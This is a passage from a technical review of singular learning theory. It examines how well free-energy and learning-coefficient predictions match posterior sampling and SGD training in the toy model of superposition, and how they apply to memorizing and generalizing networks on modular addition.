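The method also fails at large n. At n = 4,000, most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, so the share of 6-gons depended mostly on how many chains started near the 6-gon and doesn't measure the posterior. According to the formula, the 6-gon should be more than 10²² times as probable as the 5⁺-gon at that n. At n = 1,000, every chain still moved between solutions. The method is usable from about 400 examples to somewhere above 1,000, and the predicted switch falls within that range.

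### How much the match with 601 proves

The switch happened between the two predicted solutions, in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted number of examples. The closeness of the match is harder to interpret, for three reasons.

The constant term in the free energy contains more than the prior. Suppose the loss rises as a·u² when we move a distance u in one direction. Integrating exp(−n a u²) over u gives √(π/(na)), so this direction adds ½ log n + ½ log(a/π) to the free energy. λ counts the ½ log n, but Chen and colleagues leave out the constant ½ log(a/π). At the 6-gon, moving a single bias by u raises the loss by about 0.17u², which makes this constant about −1.5. The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon. If each contributed −1.5, the predicted switch would move from 601 to about 340. This estimate is rough, since the three extra directions are not all changes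 of a single bias and the volume of the 5-gon's free directions matters too. But it suggests that the omitted constants are at least as large as the one Chen and colleagues included.

The definition of the likelihood is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues write the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), which would make the loss in the free-energy formula half the squared error, but the losses in the table are the full squared error. They do not discuss the discrepancy. The prediction of 601 holds if the sampler left out the ½. If the sampler used it, ΔL should be halved and the predicted switch moves to about 1,317, far outside the observed range. Including the ½ would delay the predicted switch, while the omitted constants would bring it forward, so the two effects could partly cancel.

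The third reason is chance variation between datasets. The formula uses the population loss, but the posterior depends on the examples drawn. Among 600 examples, each feature appears about 100 times, give or take 9. If the feature that a 5-gon omits appears nine times fewer than expected, the 5-gon's free energy falls by about 2.9 relative to the 6-gon's, which delays the switch by about 150 examples. A 5-gon can omit any of the six features, so the posterior favors 5-gons that omit the rarest one in the dataset. Averaging over ten datasets reduces the scatter but does not remove this advantage for the 5-gon.

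The samples at n = 1,000 suggest that the real posterior changes more gradually than the formula predicts. The formula makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon at this n, so 3,000 samples should contain about two 5-gons, and fewer than one sample in 50,000 should be a 5⁺-gon. But in the run that Chen and colleagues plotted, the 5-gons formed a visible cluster and a few 5⁺-gons appeared. An unusual dataset or a likelihood that includes the ½ could explain the difference.

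In this 18-parameter model, the experiment therefore supports the formula's predictions of which solution the posterior favors and of the order of magnitude of n at which the favored solution changes. It does not show that the formula can predict that n to within a few dozen examples, or that the prior is the main part of the constant term.

### Uncertain coefficients for the 4-gons

The prediction for the 5-gon and the 6-gon uses exact values of λ. The exact coefficients of the 4-gons with six features are unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimated them with SGLD for the theoretical curves. They chose a step size for each group of solutions, ran ten chains per solution, and discarded every chain in which more than 5 percent of the samples had a lower loss than the solution.

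The three solutions with known coefficients show how accurate this is:

| Solution | Exact λ | Estimated λ̂ | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. The errors partly cancel when we subtract one estimate from another, so the estimates for the 5-gon and the 6-gon would still have predicted a switch at about 540 examples. However, the estimates for the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon differ by 0.9, although their coefficients are equal.

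Nobody can check the error in λ for the 4-gons, and a small error changes the prediction. The predicted crossing from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, at about 380 examples, assumes that λ is 5 for the 4⁺-gon. Chen and colleagues' own estimate is 5.76, with a standard deviation of 1.53, and using it moves the crossing to about 237. Both crossings fall in the range where the samples are hard to classify, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is unaffected.

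### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and should dominate at every n, and it did in the samples. This is an easy test, because no other solution can compensate for its higher loss as n grows.

With five features, the 5-gon has a loss of 0.0158 and the 4-gon a loss of 0.0667. The formula predicts that the posterior switches from favoring the 4-gon to favoring the 5-gon. It also predicts that the posterior never favors the 4⁺-gon, even though that solution has a lower loss (0.0567) than the 4-gon. The samples matched both predictions.

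The timing of the switch is less certain with five features than with six. The curvature of the loss around the 4-gon depends on the direction of approach, so Chen and colleagues list several possible values of λ for it, from 4 to 5.5. The predicted switch is at about 383 examples with λ = 4 and about 186 with λ = 5.5. The five-feature experiment therefore confirms the order of the solutions but is a weak test of the critical sample size.

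### A later extension

Neubauer and Assis later studied the same model with six features and two dimensions. They report reproducing Chen and colleagues' results, but the experiments they describe are about 4,000 training runs, not samples from the posterior, so they do not independently check the switch near 600 examples. They wanted to see what happens when several features can be active at once. The best solution then changes with the sparsity, which is the chance that a given feature is zero. The solutions with the lowest loss were 6-gons at a sparsity of 0.964 and above, a 5-gon with only mirror symmetry at 0.938, and various 4-gons at 0.811. The regular polygons in Chen and colleagues' table thus apply to very sparse data.

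Neubauer and Assis also describe a 6-gon missing from Chen and colleagues' list, with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. They call it the global minimum for six features in two dimensions. Zhongtian Chen told them that his group had not classified it because the loss is not analytic there. But whether it has the lowest loss depends on the data. Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, and this 6-gon reproduces a single active feature of that kind perfectly. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the posterior experiment, it outputs 0 for features weaker than 0.5, and its loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). That is higher than the loss of the 5-gon and of the 6-gon in the table, so the finding does not affect the comparison at n = 601.

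## The toy model of superposition: what gradient descent does

At 1,000 examples, most samples from the posterior of the six-feature model are 6-gons. Chen and colleagues also trained the model by SGD on 1,000 examples. The runs moved through the same set of polygons, from high loss and low λ̂ toward low loss and high λ̂, but the researchers never saw a 5-gon turn into a 6-gon.

### Two sets of training runs

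SGD slows down near a critical point, and the loss curve flattens. Chen and colleagues count a training transition when a run goes from near one critical point to near another without passing near a third.

In their first experiment, every run began at a 4-gon with random noise (standard deviation 0.01) added to the parameters. SGD used batches of 20 examples and a step size of 0.005 for 4,500 passes through the data (225,000 steps). They chose this start so that runs would meet high-loss solutions early and make transitions that are easy to see. An appendix shows every run out of 30 random seeds that made a transition. There are seven, besides the example that opens the paper, so about three quarters of the runs made no transition.

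The second experiment had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, again on 1,000 examples. The runs started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100, where simple, high-loss solutions have much of the probability.

In both experiments the loss settled at the levels of solutions already in the catalogue. This is good evidence for the catalogue, which Chen and colleagues derived from the population loss. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian theory, because any method that follows the gradient slows down near points where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues give this explanation alongside the Bayesian one.

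### The loss falls and λ̂ rises

Chen and colleagues estimated λ̂ at the run's current parameters every 30 passes, using 500 steps of Langevin sampling. In each transition the loss dropped and λ̂ jumped. In their first example, the network moves from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon. At the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon it reproduces three features, outputs a constant for two and returns zero for the last. It reproduces four features at the 4⁺-gon and five at the 5-gon.

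They list four sequences:

- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻

These contain eight distinct steps. The losses in the table below come from the closed formula for the population loss. The coefficients are exact for the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon and estimates for the 4-gons. The last column gives the solution of the critical-size equation for each step, with the prior's contribution as the only constant term.

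| Step | Loss | λ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.62 → 1.69 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.90 → 2.10 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.60 → 3.39 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.10 → 2.99 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.10 → 5.76 | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.39 → 5.30 | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.76 → 7 | 237 |
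| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | about 1,590 |

The λ̂ values that Chen and colleagues recorded during training are rougher than the estimates in the table. They had to use one set of sampler settings throughout every run because they could not know in advance which solutions a run would visit. λ̂ was negative at the most degenerate solutions. They argue that the values are still in the right order, and the order does agree with the table.

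In six of the eight steps, the solution's label loses one plus and one minus together, a pattern that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. A feature marked with a plus has its ReLU on, so a change in its arrow changes the output, and the gradient can make the arrow grow. At a corner marked with a minus, the ReLU is off, and a small change in the bias has no effect. This suggests that a feature with a constant output grows an arrow and takes over the corner of a feature that is switched off. The step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon has no such corner, so the growing arrow makes a fifth one.

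Three of the four sequences stop at the 4-gon, the 4⁻-gon and the 4⁻⁻-gon, which have no pluses left. All their missing features are switched off, and the gradient does not change them. In Neubauer and Assis's runs, too, features that began with a short arrow and a large negative bias usually stayed "dead" to the end, and these features seemed to be the main reason runs from noisy 4-gons finished with a higher loss. So the gradient alone accounts for much of the order in which the solutions appear, and for where the runs stop.

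### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on the paired steps, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that every training transition has a matching Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition without a matching training transition does not contradict the hypothesis.

Their broad definition of a Bayesian transition includes any case where two solutions swap ranks in posterior probability, even if a third is far more probable than both. The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon counts as a transition only because the definition allows this.

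To test the hypothesis, they plotted the free energies of each pair against n, with a band of one standard deviation around each estimated λ, and looked for a crossing. They conclude that all the observed transitions have a matching Bayesian transition, except possibly 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, for which they call the analysis inconclusive. These two are hard to judge because the crossings in the table fall at 23 and 14 examples, too few to rely on a formula for large n. The estimated coefficients also differ by only 0.20 and 0.07, while the estimates themselves vary by almost 1 between sampling runs.

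The other six are less certain than this verdict suggests. Five of their crossings lie below 400 examples, where the posterior samples are hard to classify. The sixth, at about 1,590, lies above the range where Chen and colleagues showed that the sampler works. So for all eight steps, the evidence of a Bayesian transition comes from the formula, not from the posterior samples. The samples clearly show only one Bayesian transition, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and SGD did not make that transition.

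### How easily the hypothesis could have failed

Suppose that a step lowers the loss and that the two constant terms are equal. The free energies then cross where

n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|

If λ falls, the right side is negative and no n satisfies the equation. If λ rises, a crossing almost always exists. The left side is at least 2.72 for n above 1 and grows without limit, so λ only has to rise by more than 2.72 times the drop in loss. Chen and colleagues state the condition simply as a rise in λ. Each step between 4-gons lowers the loss by 0.049, so a rise of 0.13 is enough. Only 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ falls short of this, and it has a crossing only because the prior's contribution differs between the two solutions.

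If the constants are equal, the hypothesis predicts only that λ rises when the loss falls. It doesn't limit the n at which the crossing happens, and that n could be far from the 1,000 examples in the training set.

The prediction that λ rises as the loss falls is also easy to satisfy in this model. The catalogue's 18 families of solutions form 153 pairs. By the exact coefficients where they exist and the estimates elsewhere, the family with the lower loss has the higher λ in 151 of them. The exceptions are the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon with the 4⁻⁻-gon, where λ̂ falls slightly as the loss falls, and the 5⁺-gon with the 6-gon, where λ is equal. If we drew eight pairs at random and moved from the higher loss to the lower in each, λ would rise in all eight about nine times out of ten. SGD is designed to lower the loss, so the rise in λ̂ mostly reflects the catalogue, in which each extra feature the network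 reproduces constrains more parameters.

The starting points also favored simple solutions. Chen and colleagues describe their opening example as a kind of Occam's razor, in which SGD accepts high-loss solutions early on because they are simple. But the runs began at noisy 4-gons, or at samples from a posterior that favors simple solutions, so they started out simple whether or not SGD favors simplicity. A fairer test would start some runs at complex solutions with high loss, if the model has any, and see whether SGD avoids them.

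Chen and colleagues also derive a condition that is harder to meet. If a run makes several transitions in the same order as the Bayesian transitions, the critical sample sizes should increase along the sequence. They increase in all three sequences with more than one step: from 23 to 94, from 82 to 222, and from 190 to 237 to about 1,590. Since each step between 4-gons lowers the loss by the same amount, the increase mostly means that later steps add more to λ̂ than earlier ones, which falling loss does not guarantee.

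One part of this result is weak, as they partly acknowledge. The critical sizes for the steps into and out of the 4⁺-gon, 190 and 237, both depend on the estimate of 5.76 for the 4⁺-gon's learning coefficient. If the true value were 6, which is well within the estimate's error, the sizes would be 222 and 195, which is the wrong order.

### The missing step to the 6-gon

Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although at n = 1,000 the formula favors the 6-gon by about 1,700 to 1. They suggest that the move may have a low probability at each step, or that a barrier of high loss separates the two solutions.

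SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, even though the formula puts the posterior odds at n = 1,000 at about 30 to 1 in favor of the 5-gon. The matching Bayesian transition happens only at a sample size more than 1.5 times that of the training set. The runs that stopped earlier are further from the posterior. One of the plotted runs finished at the 4⁻-gon, and the formula favors the 6-gon over it by more than 10³² to 1. These networks trained on a fixed dataset for 225,000 steps. If the theory is that SGD ends up where the free energy is lowest, this experiment contradicts it.

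The geometry of the 5-gon explains why a run can stay there. Suppose its sixth bias is −0.5 and its sixth arrow is shorter than 0.24. These values lie inside the 5-gon's flat region, so no example in any batch produces a gradient on the bias or on the arrow's two coordinates, and SGD leaves all three parameters unchanged. Random batches don't move them either, because the noise in SGD comes from differences between gradients, and here the gradients are all zero. For such a 5-gon, the low probability per step that Chen and colleagues mention is effectively zero.

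These three parameters are the same free directions that give the 5-gon its lower λ. They add volume in the posterior, which keeps the 5-gon favored up to about 600 examples but is outweighed after that. They also remove the force that would move an SGD run elsewhere, and this effect holds at any sample size. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, which explores low-dimensional artificial loss landscapes, is named for the general effect.

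By the same argument, the move to the 5⁺-gon is puzzling, because the frozen sixth bias has to become positive. The run must have reached a 5-gon whose sixth feature was at the edge of the flat region, where some examples still activated it. We cannot check this, because none of the runs that Chen and colleagues plot individually include this step.

A run that reaches the 5⁺-gon is also stuck, for a different reason. Its sixth output is on, so the gradient acts on the sixth arrow and shrinks it. Growing the arrow to length u lowers the loss by about 0.097u² because the network reproduces the sixth feature better, but raises it by about 0.190u² because the network responds wrongly to the other five features. Chen and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss at the 5⁺-gon and found it positive in all 18 directions except rotation. The 5⁺-gon is therefore a true local minimum, and a run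 can leave it only by increasing the loss. Even the posterior sampler rarely left it at n = 4,000.

The starting point therefore strongly affects which solution a run reaches. Neubauer and Assis trained 200 networks from noisy 4-gons and 200 from a 6-gon at each of several sparsity levels. On the sparsest data the 6-gon had the lowest loss, but runs from 4-gons seldom reached it. Neubauer also tried a few runs with a step size of 0.05, ten times larger, and these reached 6-gons more often. Their data differ from Chen and colleagues', but the comparison between starting points is still valid within their data. The posterior does not depend on the starting point or the step size, so it cannot explain these differences.

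One response is to change the theory to account for what SGD can reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD's long-run distribution around a solution, if one exists, is a tempered posterior (one that weights the data differently) with a correction for which regions are accessible. In the toy model, that correction would have to cancel odds of 10³² to 1.

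### Learning from saddle to saddle

Theorists knew long before these experiments that gradient descent can learn in steps, with the loss falling and the complexity rising at each step. The simplest case is the linear network, which has no ReLU. All its fixed points except the best solutions are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A run may slow down at a saddle, but it does not stay there. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, describe all the other fixed points of a three-layer network as unstable, with no local minimum that isn't also a global one.

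We can see where the steps come from by calculating how a two-layer linear network learns. The matrix it has to learn splits into independent patterns, each with a strength σ, its singular value. Suppose the network begins with a tiny amount ρ of every pattern. When the two layers are in balance, the learned amount u of a pattern grows at the rate 2u(σ − u). This growth is exponential while u is small, and the pattern takes a time of about log(1/ρ)/(2σ) to become visible. With ρ equal to one millionth, a pattern of strength 2 appears at time 3.5 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 6.9. The loss is almost flat between these times.

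*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains a precise theorem of this kind. The network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ. At each saddle it computes the best approximation to its target that uses only the patterns learned so far.

Each new pattern raises the rank of the learned matrix by one. A 100 by 100 matrix of rank r takes 200r − r² numbers to specify, so the second pattern raises the count from 199 to 396. As in the toy model, loss falls in steps while complexity rises in steps. This argument doesn't use a prior, a posterior or a sample size. The waiting time depends on how small the initial weights are.

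How much has been proved depends on the network. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjecture that training from very small weights visits saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a sparse global minimum, but they prove only the passage from the first saddle to the second. For diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes the whole training path of a two-layer network in the limit where the initial weights go to zero. The path jumps from saddle to saddle, and a short algorithm computes the saddles and jump times in advance, whereas the free-energy formula does not predict the course of training.

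Much less is certain with ReLU. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), earlier analyses of deep nonlinear networks all relied on showing that the network behaves like a linear one, although experiments on deep ReLU networks show several plateaus. Saddle-to-saddle learning has therefore not been proved for the toy model and describes it only by analogy.

The analogy is limited because linear networks have no traps, whereas the toy model has the 5⁺-gon and the flat regions where features are switched off, both of which come from the ReLU. The kinds of degeneracy can also differ. For linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland give the rule that λ equals half the number of directions that leave the solution set. The 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon obey this rule, so the comparison is fair for them. The 4-gons, where the loss is not analytic, may not obey it.

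Chen and colleagues note that the toy model without its ReLU, and with features of unequal importance, reduces to principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data whose loss has one global minimum and a series of saddles at successively lower losses. They present the free energy as a possible theoretical basis for what others had observed in linear networks. Their SGD experiments cannot show that this explanation is the right one, because the older account gives the same pattern of paired steps.

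Varying the number of training examples could help distinguish saddle-to-saddle learning from the posterior's preference as explanations for where SGD finishes. Saddle-to-saddle learning depends on the starting weights and the shape of the loss, and more data changes that shape only slightly once the sample is reasonably large. The posterior's preference between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, however, reverses near 600 examples. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in both experiments. If the posterior's preference guides SGD, runs on 400 and on 1,000 examples with the same starting points and number of steps should finish in different solutions. If they finish in the same solutions, the preference has no visible effect on them.

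## Modular addition: measuring memorizing and generalizing networks

A network trained on modular addition can fit its training data either by memorizing the answers or by learning the rule. Both solutions reach nearly the same training loss, close to zero, so the theory predicts a move toward lower λ. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, SGD moved to lower loss and higher λ̂.

### The task and its two solutions

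The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to return the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 53, for example, 40 and 20 give 7. The network trains on a random fraction of the p² possible pairs, and the rest form the test set.

A network that stores its training pairs like a lookup table learns nothing about the other pairs. In 2022 Power and colleagues found that small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, often start this way. They reach 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, but their accuracy on the held-out pairs jumps only much later. Power and colleagues named this grokking. According to Gromov's summary of their results in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), the jump requires a minimum amount of training data and comes sooner with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

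In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer correctly adds pairs it was not trained on. The network places the numbers evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p for some whole number k, called a frequency. Adding b means turning by b's angle, and a full turn returns to the starting point, just as the remainder returns to 0 when the sum reaches p.

Gromov shows that a simpler network with squared hidden values can do the same. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, each hidden neuron shifts both angles by amounts that differ between neurons, adds their cosines, and squares the sum. Ignoring the shifts, the square contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The output weights combine the neurons so that the cos(A + B) terms add up and the others nearly cancel. The score for a candidate answer q is then proportional to a sum of cos(2πk(a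 + b − q)/p) over the frequencies k, which is highest when q is the correct remainder.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors on the circle. With p = 53 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.993. With k = 26, that next number lies almost opposite the correct answer. Networks therefore use several frequencies, and researchers call the part of the network that handles each one a circuit. Some networks average the two points on the circle (the pizza algorithm) instead of using rotation (the clock algorithm).

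According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

### What the equal-loss case predicts

A lookup table has to fix some weights for every pair it stores, so its λ should grow with the number of training pairs. The λ of the Fourier solution should depend on p but not on how many pairs the network was trained on. The theory therefore predicts that λ falls when the network generalizes, while the training loss stays flat.

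The learning coefficient predicts the direction of the change and where training should finish. It doesn't predict that memorization comes first, because with a fixed dataset and similar constant terms the posterior would favor the Fourier solution throughout.

### Estimates for trained networks

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) tested this at a two-day hackathon in Melbourne. Their network turns each input into a short list of learned numbers, multiplies each list by its own matrix, and adds the results. It then applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies by a final matrix to get one score for each possible answer. They say their networks have about 500 to 8,000 neurons but seem to mean weights, since they also call Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, which has 12 weights, a 12-neuron network.

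They estimated λ̂ with Lau and colleagues' method for five primes between 23 and 53, averaging five training runs for each. The averages grew almost exactly linearly with p, at about 8p. This alone is weak evidence, because the number of weights also grows linearly with p. But when they made the network more than three times larger, λ̂ rose only slightly, so it is not just a measure of the number of weights.

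λ̂ also hardly depended on how many circuits a network had learned. At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, and their estimates were within about 10 percent of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this with the geometry of crossing solution sets. If any one circuit is enough to solve the task, the near-optimal settings form several surfaces that cross. In simple cases a crossing has the same λ as one of its surfaces, just as the loss a²b² has the same exponent along its cross as along either axis. They caution that this picture is too simple, because a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than its separate circuits would suggest. They expect the independence to hold only for moderate amounts of regularization.

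The slope is harder to reconcile with theory. They expected 4p for the smallest network that solves the task, and suggest that the sampler explores solutions made of two circuits, which would give 8p. However, they define their coefficient d by a probability proportional to ε^(d/2), so d is twice Lau and colleagues' λ, and the expected 4p corresponds to λ = 2p. If they used Lau and colleagues' formula without doubling the result, their estimates are four times too high rather than two. Cullen and colleagues' exact coefficients avoid this kind of problem.

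For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same architecture on random commutative operations, where the answers follow no rule and the network has to memorize them. For p up to 25, λ̂ was almost exactly the number of training pairs, 0.8p², plus a constant. The fit was worse for larger p, which they attribute to the networks being too small to store all the answers.

| p | Memorizing trend, 0.8p² | Generalizing trend, 8p |
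|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 (extrapolated) |
| 25 | 500 | 200 |
| 53 | 2,247 (extrapolated) | 424 |

The order of the estimates matches the prediction and does not depend on the uncertain factor of two, as long as both sets were treated the same way. The exact match with the number of training pairs is less informative than it looks. Addition gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer, so the 500 training pairs at p = 25 contain only about 308 different facts. The match makes sense only if the network stores the two orders of most pairs separately, which it may do because it has a separate matrix for each input.

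The estimate for memorizing networks also grows with the dataset, staying about as large as n. The free-energy formula assumes that λ stays fixed as n goes to infinity, so it is unreliable for these networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob similarly point out that Watanabe's theorems assume few outputs and unlimited data, whereas this task has only p² possible examples and p possible answers, which is a lot for that many examples.

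A memorizing network does not always have the higher λ̂. In a footnote, Lakkapragada reports a regression on sinusoidal data in which a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ̂ than a linear model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so this is only weak evidence about which solution a single network would adopt. Nobody has compared λ̂ for the clock and pizza solutions. Panickssery and Vaintrob planned a later post on telling the two apart but give no λ̂ for either.

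### Estimates during training

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ̂ at 25 evenly spaced checkpoints during training. They restricted the sampler to moving at right angles to the loss gradient at its starting point. According to a reply to a commenter, this makes the checkpoint a critical point for the sampler and should stop it from jumping to a region of lower loss. The restriction removes the slope but not any downward curvature, so the sampler can still leave a saddle. They also adjusted the temperature and, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not filter out bad chains. They say these estimates are sensitive to the settings and have no exact theoretical value to match.

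They concluded that λ̂ follows the held-out loss and reflects the move from memorizing to generalizing, although the sampler uses only training data. Another commenter disagreed, because the held-out loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, and they could not find that moment in the λ̂ curve. λ̂ began to climb faster, but the falling training loss could explain that.

This objection is serious, because the equal-loss case predicts that λ̂ will fall, not rise. The rise may be due to the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on 20 percent of the pairs at p = 97 and reports that with larger fractions they generalize without the usual delay. The fraction at which the delay disappears varies with the setup, since Gromov saw a delay at 49 percent. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used 80 percent for addition, as they did for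 the random operations, their network may have learned the rule while its training loss was still falling. The run would then have no equal-loss stage to measure.

A third commenter asked how many of the flat directions came from dead neurons, which are inactive on nearly all the training data. Dead neurons lower the true λ, so it is correct to count them. But if they account for most of the flat directions, λ̂ reflects how many neurons the network uses and reveals little about its algorithm.

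Researchers later repeated the measurement on a network that clearly grokked and found that λ̂ closely followed the held-out loss. One reason to expect this is that the expected generalization error in the Bayesian setting is λ/n to leading order, though they acknowledged that training steps are not examples. Another participant plotted the L2 norm of the weights over training, saw much the same curve, and concluded that the two quantities measure basically the same thing in this setup. Someone replied that theory gives no general reason for them to agree, since a Gaussian prior puts the norm in the constant term and λ in the log n term. In transformers trained on in-context regression, λ̂ falls during some stages while the norm grows. Someone else thought regularization alone could explain grokking.

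The last view is plausible because weight decay favors small weights. If the Fourier solution has smaller weights than the lookup table, weight decay moves the network toward it whatever its λ. Separating the two explanations requires a network in which the norm and λ should change in opposite directions, and Gromov's network may be one. It groks under plain gradient descent without regularization, and its weights begin to grow when grokking begins, so a fall in λ̂ at that point could not be a side effect of shrinking weights.

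### More than one measure, more than one task

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained a network on addition mod 53 and tracked λ̂ alongside a count of the features the network used. They got the count by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the first network's internal activity into separate features, and weighting each feature by its share of the total activity. λ̂ rose at first and then fell smoothly for the rest of training. The feature count dropped sharply when the network generalized, around the 60th pass through the data.

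λ̂ falls, as predicted, but again the curve does not mark when the network generalizes. Bereska and colleagues, who present the result as exploratory, report a correlation of 0.908 between the two measures. Two curves that rise and then fall over the same run will usually correlate strongly, so this correlation doesn't show that the two measures capture the same thing.

A student project for an online AI safety course trained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication mod 113 at the same time. Each training set had 16,900 problems, 30 to 70 percent of them additions. λ̂ rose quickly while the network overfitted, then fell as the network generalized. It dropped only once, though the student had expected a separate drop for each operation. The drop began earlier when one operation dominated the training set.

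If no problem was repeated, a training set that is 65 percent addition contains 86 percent of all possible additions but only 46 percent of the multiplications. The dominant operation may therefore have generalized first because the network trained on a larger fraction of its possible problems. λ̂ is a single number for the whole network, so two gradual declines that overlap would look like one. Large spikes in the loss also made the curves noisy. For both reasons, the result does not rule out two separate transitions.

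In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer trained on four arithmetic operations mod 97. They estimated complexity by sorting the weights into four bins and measuring how well short programs could generate small blocks of the result. This measure fell steeply as the network began to generalize. In the final network, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy.

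Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ̂ for the transformer. They took their λ values from a separate model, a p by p table of weights between frequencies, and approximated λ as half the number of nonzero entries. This gives p²/2 for memorizing (about 4,700 at p = 97) and p/2 for generalizing (48.5). They acknowledge that the collapse to a sparse solution is built in, because the model's training objective penalizes nonzero entries.

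They also apply the free-energy formula backwards when explaining the switch. They assume the generalizing solution has a small extra loss and argue that the complexity term eventually outweighs it as n grows. But n times a fixed loss grows faster than log n, so at their critical sample size the preference would move from generalizing to memorizing. Their conclusion would hold if the extra loss shrank during training, and they do call it transient. In that case, though, the switch would be caused by the falling loss, not the growing n.

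*Less is More* (2025) measures the dimension of the cloud of points that a network's internal representations form on the training data. This dimension is a property of the representations and not of the loss, so it does not estimate λ, but the experiment includes a useful control. The dimension fell significantly in the runs that grokked. In the two runs that did not generalize, with 10 and 15 percent of the data, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. None of the λ̂ experiments above includes a comparable control, which would be a curve of λ̂ over training for a run on the same addition task that keeps memorizing.

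### Predictions fixed in advance

Panickssery and Vaintrob came closest to fixing a prediction before seeing the result. They had theoretical values for both kinds of network and say they expected the estimates to miss by more than a factor of ten. But they left the derivation of 4p for a later post, say the agreement holds for an appropriate choice of sampler settings, and proposed the two-circuit explanation after seeing 8p. The estimates did put the two kinds of network in the right order, which is much stronger evidence than the match in absolute values because a wrong order would have been obvious.

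The student project stated a falsifiable hypothesis, but the two separate drops it predicted did not appear. The hypothesis concerned how clearly λ̂ shows stages of learning, not which solution the network would adopt.

The measurements imply a prediction that none of these experiments tested. If each memorized pair adds 1 to λ̂ and the Fourier solution has a λ̂ of 8p, memorizing is simpler whenever the training set has fewer than 8p pairs, or a fraction 8/p of the total. That is about 15 percent at p = 53 and 8 percent at p = 97. Varma and colleagues had already proposed a critical dataset size above which a generalizing circuit uses its weights more efficiently than a memorizing one. They also found that a network that has grokked can return to memorizing when it continues training on a smaller dataset, which is consistent with such a threshold. The constant 8 comes from one architecture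 and an uncertain normalization, so an experimenter would have to measure it again before predicting the threshold.

Even an accurate threshold would not fully predict what a network learns. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) trained networks on 3,225 pairs at modulus 127, about three times the 8p threshold. With this much data and the Adam optimizer, networks learned the Fourier solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but learned one that did not generalize at 0.005. The posterior does not include the learning rate, so it does not account for this difference.

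## Modular addition: exact coefficients in networks with squared activations

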